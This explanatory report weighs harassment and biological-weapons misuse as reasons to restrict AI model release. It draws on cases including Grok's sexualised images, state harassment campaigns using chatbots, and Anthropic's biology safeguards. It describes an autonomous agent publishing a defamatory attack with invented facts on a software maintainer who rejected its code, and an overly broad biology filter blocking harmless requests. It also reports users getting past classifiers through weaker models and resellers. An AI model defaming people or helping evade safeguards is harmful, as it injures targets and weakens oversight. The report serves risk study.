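# Harassment and biological weapons as reasons to restrict the release of AI systems

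## The release decision and the two kinds of misuse

After training a model, an AI developer must decide who outside the company may use it and in what form. The options range from private access for a few laboratories to a file that anyone can download. Wider access lets more people benefit from the model, but also makes it available to people who want to hurt others. Two kinds of misuse recur in arguments for restricting release: harassment (abuse of a chosen person through messages, smears or fabricated images) and biological weapons (germs or toxins spread deliberately to cause disease).

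Harassment is common, and people already use AI for it. Biological attacks are rare but could kill far more people than any harasser could. A developer who publishes a model makes it available for both uses, so a judgement about release has to cover both, even though the evidence for each is quite different.

### The range of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and ranked the ways of releasing them in six levels of openness: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside research and audits easier but risks harder to control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on this scheme but would have regulators run the tiers of access instead of developers.

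For misuse, the key distinction is who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. As long as the developer keeps the weights, it has some control over how people use the model.

The narrowest release goes to vetted users only. OpenAI chose this for a model specialised in biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure environment. The company began with business customers in the United States and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. A separate tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's general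 models for biology once they have explained who they are and what they want to do. Vetting does not fully prevent unapproved access, since approved users can share a screen or a password, as Solaiman points out. It also works much better against biological weapons than against harassment, because a company can identify and check professional biologists, but almost anyone might want help with a message or a photograph.

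A hosted model is open to a wider public but runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can filter requests, log them, limit their number, ban an account or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic used most of these powers when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, came with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect requests in restricted areas, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, went to a small group of partners in cyber defence, with a biology programme to follow. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on both for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two forms have identical weights.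 On biological risk, it reports that the company thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Hosting also lets a developer revise its decisions after release. Anthropic suspended access to both forms and later restored it. The early biology filter was deliberately broad and caught many harmless requests, including questions from people about their lab results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

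With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. The developer can no longer filter or log its use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer must rely mostly on work done before release, such as testing and choosing training data. It can also ask hosting sites to act against versions modified for abuse, or attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but licences are weak protection. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Companies that favour openness also accept that release means losing control. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just published two open models, calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and recommends proceeding in stages.

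A developer can combine these forms over time, for instance by hosting a model first and publishing the weights after seeing how people use it. This works only if the weights stay secure until then. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Biological design tools, which learn from data such as genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, need separate treatment from chatbots, which can learn to refuse suspicious requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a biological model has no representation of the user's intent and cannot refuse, so preventing misuse depends mostly on external controls, including limits on access.

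### Four terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to harm others, such as aiming a car at a pedestrian. It does not include accidents, such as skidding on ice, or an AI system's own misbehaviour. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the risk of misuse as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

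Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If a tourist would otherwise use a phrasebook, the uplift from a translation app is how much easier it is to order dinner with the app than with the phrasebook. A model can therefore answer a dangerous question correctly and provide no uplift, if a quick web search would give the same answer.

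Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already pose. For example, a fourth shop selling kitchen knives on a street adds hardly any danger. Unlike uplift, which concerns one person's performance at a task, marginal risk concerns the world after the release, including how many people would use the new tool and what defences stand in their way. NIST limits its guidance to marginal risk.

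A threat model is an explicit account of who would do the harm, what broad stages it would involve, and where the AI would help. People use a simple one when they choose a lock, since a bolt meant for a passing thief makes much less sense against a relative with a key. The stages matter because a model may help with only some of them. NIST observes that harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, some of them physical, and that controls on materials may affect the real risk much more than anything the model can do.

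### The two routes side by side

The entries below are rough orderings, since good counts of offenders and attempts do not exist for either route.

| | Harassment with AI | Biological attack with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely offenders | Many: individuals, online groups, organised political teams | Few: from lone individuals to well-resourced groups |
| Skill needed | Little, once someone has built an easy tool | High, along with materials and laboratory work |
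| Frequency | Common and already observed | Rare; a major AI-enabled attack is still a forecast |
| Harm per event | Usually to one person or a small group, sometimes severe | Potentially mass casualties |
| How soon harm shows | Usually soon, as messages or images circulate | Possibly only when people fall ill |
| Who can still stop it | Developer of a hosted model, social platforms, image hosts, police | Developer of a hosted model, suppliers who screen orders for genetic material, security services, health agencies |

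The table is not a ranking. In February 2024, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the summary of a paper by 25 authors, judged that open models already posed a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent) and that plausible defences seemed hard to find. The biological risk is more speculative, but serious institutions plan for it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a large biological, chemical or cyber attack using AI as credible and makes nine predictions about how the first might happen.

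Harassment is more common than biological attacks, so developers can learn more about it from experience. Victims of harassment complain, and a company can study what people did with earlier models before it releases the next. NIST recommends this kind of comparison with similar models already in use. For biological attacks there is almost no such record, and waiting for one would mean waiting until a catastrophe had happened. Developers therefore have to rely largely on tests and expert opinion, which can be wrong.

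Ethics limits how both kinds of misuse can be tested. Testers cannot responsibly make a weapon to check whether a model helps with making one, or produce intimate images of real people to check whether a model can be used for that. NIST mentions both problems when it explains why testers may be unable to simulate an attacker realistically.

### From GPT-2 to the biological debate

The modern argument over release began with fears of misuse close to harassment. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) that could write a page or so of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would hold back the full model and publish a much smaller one because it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and the automatic production of abusive or faked social media posts.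 It also cited political groups that already used fake accounts and dedicated teams to troll individuals, but it did not mention biological weapons.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It planned to study each size before publishing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and watched public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. The company also sorted potential offenders into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled groups with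 long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

The monitors found discussion of misuse, mostly among people who understood little of the technology, and it had declined by mid-May. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown, however, that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four different ideologies after extra training on extremist material. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead with the release. By then students elsewhere had also built their own copies of the model, so keeping it secret could achieve less.

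It is unclear how much this proves. The offenders visible on public forums are the clumsier ones, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state groups and sophisticated criminals were much harder to observe. GPT-2 was also a weak tool that tended to repeat itself and drift off topic. Nine months was probably long enough to notice a flood of abusive posts, but it would have been a poor test for a weapons plot, because plotters have every reason to stay silent until they act.

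Concern moved towards biology in 2023. That October, researchers at MIT reported on what a malicious user might learn from open language models about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and advised policymakers against letting model weights spread. Stanford HAI objected that the MIT study did not compare the models with what the internet already offered. It added that later studies by RAND and OpenAI did make that comparison, and found no significant advantage for people with a language model. Those studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than the one Anthropic was worried about in 2026.

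In the same month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The first danger listed in the definition is helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, followed by cyber attacks and escape from human control. The list does not include harassment. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

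The NIST draft dates from the same period and covers both kinds of harm. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued a first version in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second version in January 2025 and invited further comments until 15 March. The guidance is voluntary and appears to have stayed a draft. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still lists the responses as under consideration.

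NIST gives biological and chemical weapons as an example of "potential future" harm, and sexual images of children and intimate images of real people as examples of "current" harm. Long appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, but no appendix does the same for these images. The opening examples also leave out the abusive posts and trolling that had worried OpenAI six years earlier.

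### The order of an assessment

NIST recommends that the developer list the threats before training begins, describing the offender, the chain of tasks and the harm for each, and revise the list as evidence comes in. The developer then tests the model on related tasks, starting with quick automated tests. If these cannot rule out a danger, it runs slower, more realistic tests and hires a "red team" to try to get past the safeguards. It compares the results with what offenders can already do using other tools, and estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It then chooses a form of release by asking what risk would remain under each option with the safeguards in place. NIST advises leaving a margin of safety because attackers go on learning after release, and a wider margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. If the remaining risk is still too high,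 the developer can add safeguards, narrow the release or delay it.

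## How AI has been used in harassment

An assessment begins with a list of threats, and for harassment a developer can draw much of that list from past cases. People have used AI to write abusive posts in bulk, support false complaints against a target's accounts, and make sexual images of real people. In February 2026 a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks online with little supervision, published an attack on a named man. AI's contribution to these cases ranged from saving a few hours of typing to enabling abuse that would probably not have happened without it.

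### Abusive posts in bulk

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed picture of AI in coordinated harassment, where many accounts abuse a chosen target under common direction. In it, OpenAI describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The user wrote of 300 operators in a single province, similar teams in others, and thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

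In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with the wording. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several sites, alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mention teams experimenting with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, no developer could have seen or refused those requests.

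The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed. The operation's YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that investigators found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. In one update, the user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In another, the user reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. The user was reporting to superiors and had good reason to make the work look successful.

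Later cases look similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more groups of accounts, probably in China, that mainly produced propaganda about American technology and trade. Both also tried to harass dissidents. One group asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li". The user in the February report had also described harassing him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The other group asked for large batches of short comments, and for content in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. Most of the posts that investigators traced had little or no engagement.

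Private groups have also used AI for harassment. OpenAI's February report describes a network, partly run by a contractor in Pakistan, that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. After the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* covered the case, the network generated comments attacking the magazine's journalism and left them under its Facebook and Instagram posts about music.

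AI helps such groups produce more material and work in more languages. An operator who speaks no Spanish can now use it to write twenty passable comments in Argentine Spanish in a morning. But someone still has to run the accounts, keep them from being banned and find them an audience. The Chinese operation had hundreds of staff, so AI had probably not yet replaced much of this work.

A user tied to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six posts are a tiny sample, their wording varied, and there were no human-written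 posts to compare them with, but the result fits the Chinese case, in which tens of thousands of posts from obscure accounts reached almost nobody.

View counts are a poor measure of harassment, though, because harassment can frighten the victim even if nobody else sees it. The Chinese user described a campaign against one pro-Taiwan account in which over 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments and operators sent the owner terrorist images by direct message. The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not verify most of this, and it found that three of the accounts named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025. It nevertheless advised taking the claims seriously, because the user also described physical and psychological harassment.

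### False complaints, forgeries and impersonation

The same operations tried to get platforms to silence their targets. The user described filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. In one case, the operators claimed to have sent thousands of complaints to X about a critic called Hui Bo and to have created dozens of accounts imitating his. When OpenAI checked in late November, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up imitations instead of his real account. OpenAI could not establish whether the complaints had caused the restriction.

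AI makes fake evidence easier to produce, but a false complaint succeeds only if the platform accepts it. If a platform automatically restricts accounts after enough complaints, a crowd of people can abuse it in the same way without AI.

The user also reported forgery and impersonation. A Chinese security official said that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media company to try to get material removed. They had not followed through, but the official thought the attempt showed potential. On another occasion, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In 2023, according to the user, operators circulated a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service reported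 that hoax at the time.

OpenAI does not attribute these forgeries to any AI tool, and someone with ordinary editing software could have made them. Current models can help with such work, though. OpenAI saw scammers, probably in Cambodia, use ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. AI probably helps a harasser working in a foreign language most by speeding up the work and producing convincing official prose.

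The most intimidating parts of the Chinese campaigns did not require AI. The user described police interrogating a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan post, and plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reports that most such groups use AI in limited ways to amplify operations they already run.

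### Sexual images on X

When someone uses AI to make a sexual image of a real person without their consent, the model's output is itself the harmful material. Such an image can humiliate the person however many people see it, and until recently making a convincing one took some skill.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can tag it in a conversation, and it replies publicly. xAI gave it image-editing features in December 2025, and users soon asked it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's own account had admitted "lapses in safeguards".

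Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted over 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

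The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images over eleven days. Of these, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about three million sexualised images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because that last estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

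Neither count shows how many people were victims, because the centre included images of people in underwear or swimwear and neither method could show who had consented. Some pictures, like Musk's, were jokes made by the people in them. Still, if only one in ten of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 abusive images in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

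Governments reacted within days. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, as did France, Australia and Brazil, according to TechSpot. SpaceDaily reports that several countries banned Grok. The European Commission later began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on the duties of online platforms.

X first limited image creation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism (2026) pointed out that paying users could still use it to undress people in images. The following week, X announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make such images privately. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29%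 of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, and that some images stayed available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured. The rest made up 2.94% of the conversations examined.

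The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared to measure the effect of X's rules, because the centre counted any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a picture of a real person. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because moderators had removed them. Their study does show that the abuse continued well after X had announced a ban, on nearly every day they observed.

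The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth. A company that runs a hosted service and can see who is making requests could therefore stop much of the abuse by banning a small number of accounts.

Most of the conversations targeted one person, and about 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because, in a check, their model labeled people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 99.5% for gender.

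The paper also explains why a chatbot inside a social network is especially dangerous. Previously an abuser had to find a tool, obtain photographs of the victim, make the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, the photographs were often already there, and Grok's reply was a public post. A single request therefore replaced four steps, and the victim could find the result under her own picture. Because the same service generated and distributed the images, it is hard to say how much AI and distribution each contributed to the scale of the abuse.

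There is less evidence about the effects on victims than about the images. In January, one woman replied publicly to an altered picture of herself, "Immediately delete this." Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study of image-based sexual abuse, based on interviews with 75 people, which found that victims suffered isolation and a rupture in their social lives as well as immediate distress. Those interviews predate the current tools, so they cannot show whether a synthetic image hurts as much as a real one.

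### Downloadable models of real people

Grok's owner could change the rules, but nobody can do that for an image model that people have already downloaded. Users have made many variants of such models to depict particular people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied these variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share AI models. On Civitai, they found 34,439 variants tagged as depicting a celebrity, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total since November 2022.

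Some of the people labeled as celebrities were not widely known. More than 1,000 variants had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, where one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers looked more closely at 2,083 variants based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models, and found that 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of the subjects had agreed to be depicted.

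The figures do not measure how many intimate images people made. Hawkins and colleagues created no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and judged each variant by its name, tags and description. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants on Civitai carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried explicit tags, but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what their files were for. Download counts also do not measure use, since one person might never open the file and another might make thousands of pictures with it.

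Uploads of these variants jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux. Of the Flux add-on files that people uploaded to Civitai that December, 44% were meant to depict real people. Civitai was growing anyway, and the study cannot show how many of these users would have used an older model instead. But the timing is some evidence that a better open model can lead to more abuse even when weaker ones are already available.

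As on X, a small group of users was very active. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 variants, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Unlike a heavy user of Grok, who makes many images, a heavy uploader on Civitai supplies tools to thousands of strangers, who can keep using them after the site bans the uploader.

Money seems to have played a modest part in this supply, as the variants had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether. Some users offered payment for specific work, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of these requests on Civitai, found that most were for reusable add-ons rather than finished pictures. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, which summarises a policy brief on open models, accepts that people have used them to make vast amounts of non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse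 material, but argues that sites such as Civitai are probably a better place to intervene than the models themselves.

The two image cases suggest that hosted models are not necessarily safer than open ones. Hawkins and colleagues note that abusers usually find closed models harder to use because developers filter the output. But Grok, a hosted model, was used for the largest burst of public abuse described here because its developer did not use its control over the model.

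### The agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the agent software OpenClaw, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh turned it down. In a blog entry of 12 February, the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed that the agent replied with a link to a post it had published, in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

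Shambaugh explains the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the case. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided the change was not worth making anyway.

The attack was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is only the impression of the person attacked, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. He had also wondered how other AI systems would interpret the post. Within days, the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

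Responsibility for the attack is less certain. The agent's owner came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment with very little supervision. The owner said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They left the agent running for six days afterwards and did not explain why. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

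Shambaugh's best evidence is the agent's activity record, which shows that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The research and writing also came too quickly for a person working by hand. None of this rules out a short instruction from the owner, who could send the agent messages throughout.

If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, nobody meant to harm him, so the case was not strictly misuse. But someone who did mean harm could use the same kind of agent. An agent can look up personal details, write about them and publish the result without tiring, which makes it more persistent than most human harassers. Shambaugh fears that one person with a hundred agents could go after thousands of people. His forecast is based on a single case, in which the agent soon published an apology.

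Shambaugh was also an unusually well-prepared victim. He recognised the author as an agent, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might turn up at his door, and he spent hours that day drafting a public reply. An ordinary target might not know what had happened or whom to complain to. The agent's owner had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

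## How AI could contribute to a biological attack

A developer has to base its list of biological threats on what an attacker would need to do, because there are almost no past cases to draw on.

### Five stages

A biological attack has five broad stages. Someone has to want to cause mass harm (intent), work out a way to do it (planning), obtain materials (acquisition), turn them into a weapon (production) and spread it (delivery). Failure at any one stage ends the attempt.

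If a determined attacker has an even chance of success at each of the four stages after intent, the chance of getting through all four is about 6%. Advice that made the planning certain to succeed would double this to about 12%, while help that raised the chance of success at every stage to 80% would bring it to about 41%. This example is simplified, because a competent group will tend to do well at several stages and can try again after a setback. But it shows why a developer needs to know how many stages a model helps with, as well as how much it helps with each.

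A language model could help most with planning and with troubleshooting production. It cannot supply materials or do laboratory work by itself. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans with a leading model, but planning is only one stage. AI might also affect intent, since people may be more tempted by an attack that looks feasible.

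In August 2026 the policy institute RAND published a report on preventing such attacks, covering only those at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND sees each step as another chance to stop an attempt, but thinks no single safeguard works against every attacker. The report describes six types of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science is close to America's. Withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead.

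### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Anthropic uses two threat models for biological and chemical weapons. In one, people with basic training and few resources use AI to make an existing type of weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team uses AI to make a new type.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was concerned about the less skilled group because people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and a capable enough model could raise a novice to the level of an expert. The company gives priority to germs that could cause a pandemic, partly because doing harm on that scale with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities time to notice. It rated the overall risk from novices, with its safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible".

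Expert teams already have much of the knowledge that a novice lacks. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment published in September 2026, describes the danger as a model that could replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to make a novel weapon. The possible harm is also greater, and *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, puts it far beyond the damage from past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for new ones. MCNAIR agreed that the later Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed it.

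Expert teams are probably far fewer than would-be attackers with little training, but some may have government backing. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. In its 2024 report *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, however, the think tank Center for a New American Security considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are hard to control and could harm the attacker's own people. It added that AI might eventually make these weapons more precise and so more attractive, but called this speculative.

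A safeguard that works against novices may miss experts. A filter for novices can look for requests about known weapons and the steps towards making them, but there is no list of new weapons to check against. Experts also have less need for the basic instructions that the filter withholds. They may want help analysing data, designing an experiment or writing a proposal, as a vaccine researcher would.

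Anthropic's early filters were mostly meant to stop novices, because tests showed that its 2025 models could give sophisticated users little dangerous help. The company can no longer say this of its current models, so it initially gave Fable 5 a broad biology filter. That filter protected against both kinds of attacker, but only by blocking a great deal of harmless use. A filter that checks only requests will always face this trade-off, because it cannot detect the purpose behind them.

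### Chatbots and biological design tools

General language models such as Claude and ChatGPT learn mainly from text and code. They can explain a paper, criticise a plan or suggest why an experiment failed, so they could help at several stages, and could help beginners most. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and produce predictions or new designs. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that some of these tools have an architecture much like a language model's, with DNA in place of words.

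A novice would struggle to use most design tools. They would have to know what to ask for and how to judge the result, and someone would then have to make the design in a laboratory and test it. But a design tool might give an expert ideas that aren't in any textbook. Design tools could therefore increase the damage that the most capable people can do, while chatbots could make more people capable of an attack.

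In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, published the clearest demonstration so far of what design tools can do. They used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (2026), reports that the models produced nearly 300 designs and 16 of them worked. The researchers hope to develop treatments for infections that resist antibiotics, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States.

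The experiment shows that AI can design a simple virus that works, but not that it can design one that is dangerous to people. About 95% of the designs failed, and finding the few that worked took a skilled team with a laboratory. The researchers had also excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this precaution in a commentary in *Science* but warned that others could partly undo it. They said nobody yet knows how easy this would be or how much of the missing ability it would restore.

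In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) write that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments" that would be standard elsewhere in the life sciences. They propose keeping most biological data open and restricting a narrow band that would add most to the risk of misuse. The proposal grew out of a statement endorsed by more than 100 researchers. Some developers already exclude data on viruses from their training sets, but co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins told Axios that these developers are making their best guess, because no expert guidance exists on which data pose a real risk.

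A tool that hasn't been assessed isn't necessarily dangerous. Many biological models predict things of no use to an attacker, and an elaborate test of each one would waste the time of small academic groups. But a group cannot take back a design tool after publishing it for download, and if nobody has tested the tool beforehand, nobody knows how much it could help an attacker.

RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, is also more concerned about open biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private. She told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Her team has been studying how AI agents could give people with less expertise access to biological advances.

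AI agents could weaken the distinction between general models and design tools. If a general model can choose a design tool, run it and interpret the results, its user needs to know much less. This is already happening in legitimate research. In the week of RAND's report, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company warned that, without strong safeguards, the same growing ability could help people develop weapons, and it did not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

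### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first detailed public evidence from an AI company about possible biological misuse of its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a wider report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

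The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described civilian research on altering a virus, but the work would take place at a military institute. The classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with the request. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and Claude went on to help edit write-ups of the research.

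In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on another dangerous virus. Anthropic's stronger models blocked this sort of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a more capable model could have.

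In the third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did much more of the work. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used it to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifier did not intervene, because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.

The last two cases concerned toxins, which poison but do not spread from person to person. Both researchers worked on state-supported programmes and described largely medical aims. One asked Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in official progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. These researchers were experts working on new substances that could become either medicines or poisons.

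None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The company had restricted biology on Fable and given Mythos only to selected users, so these safeguards may have worked, or the researchers may have found what they needed elsewhere.

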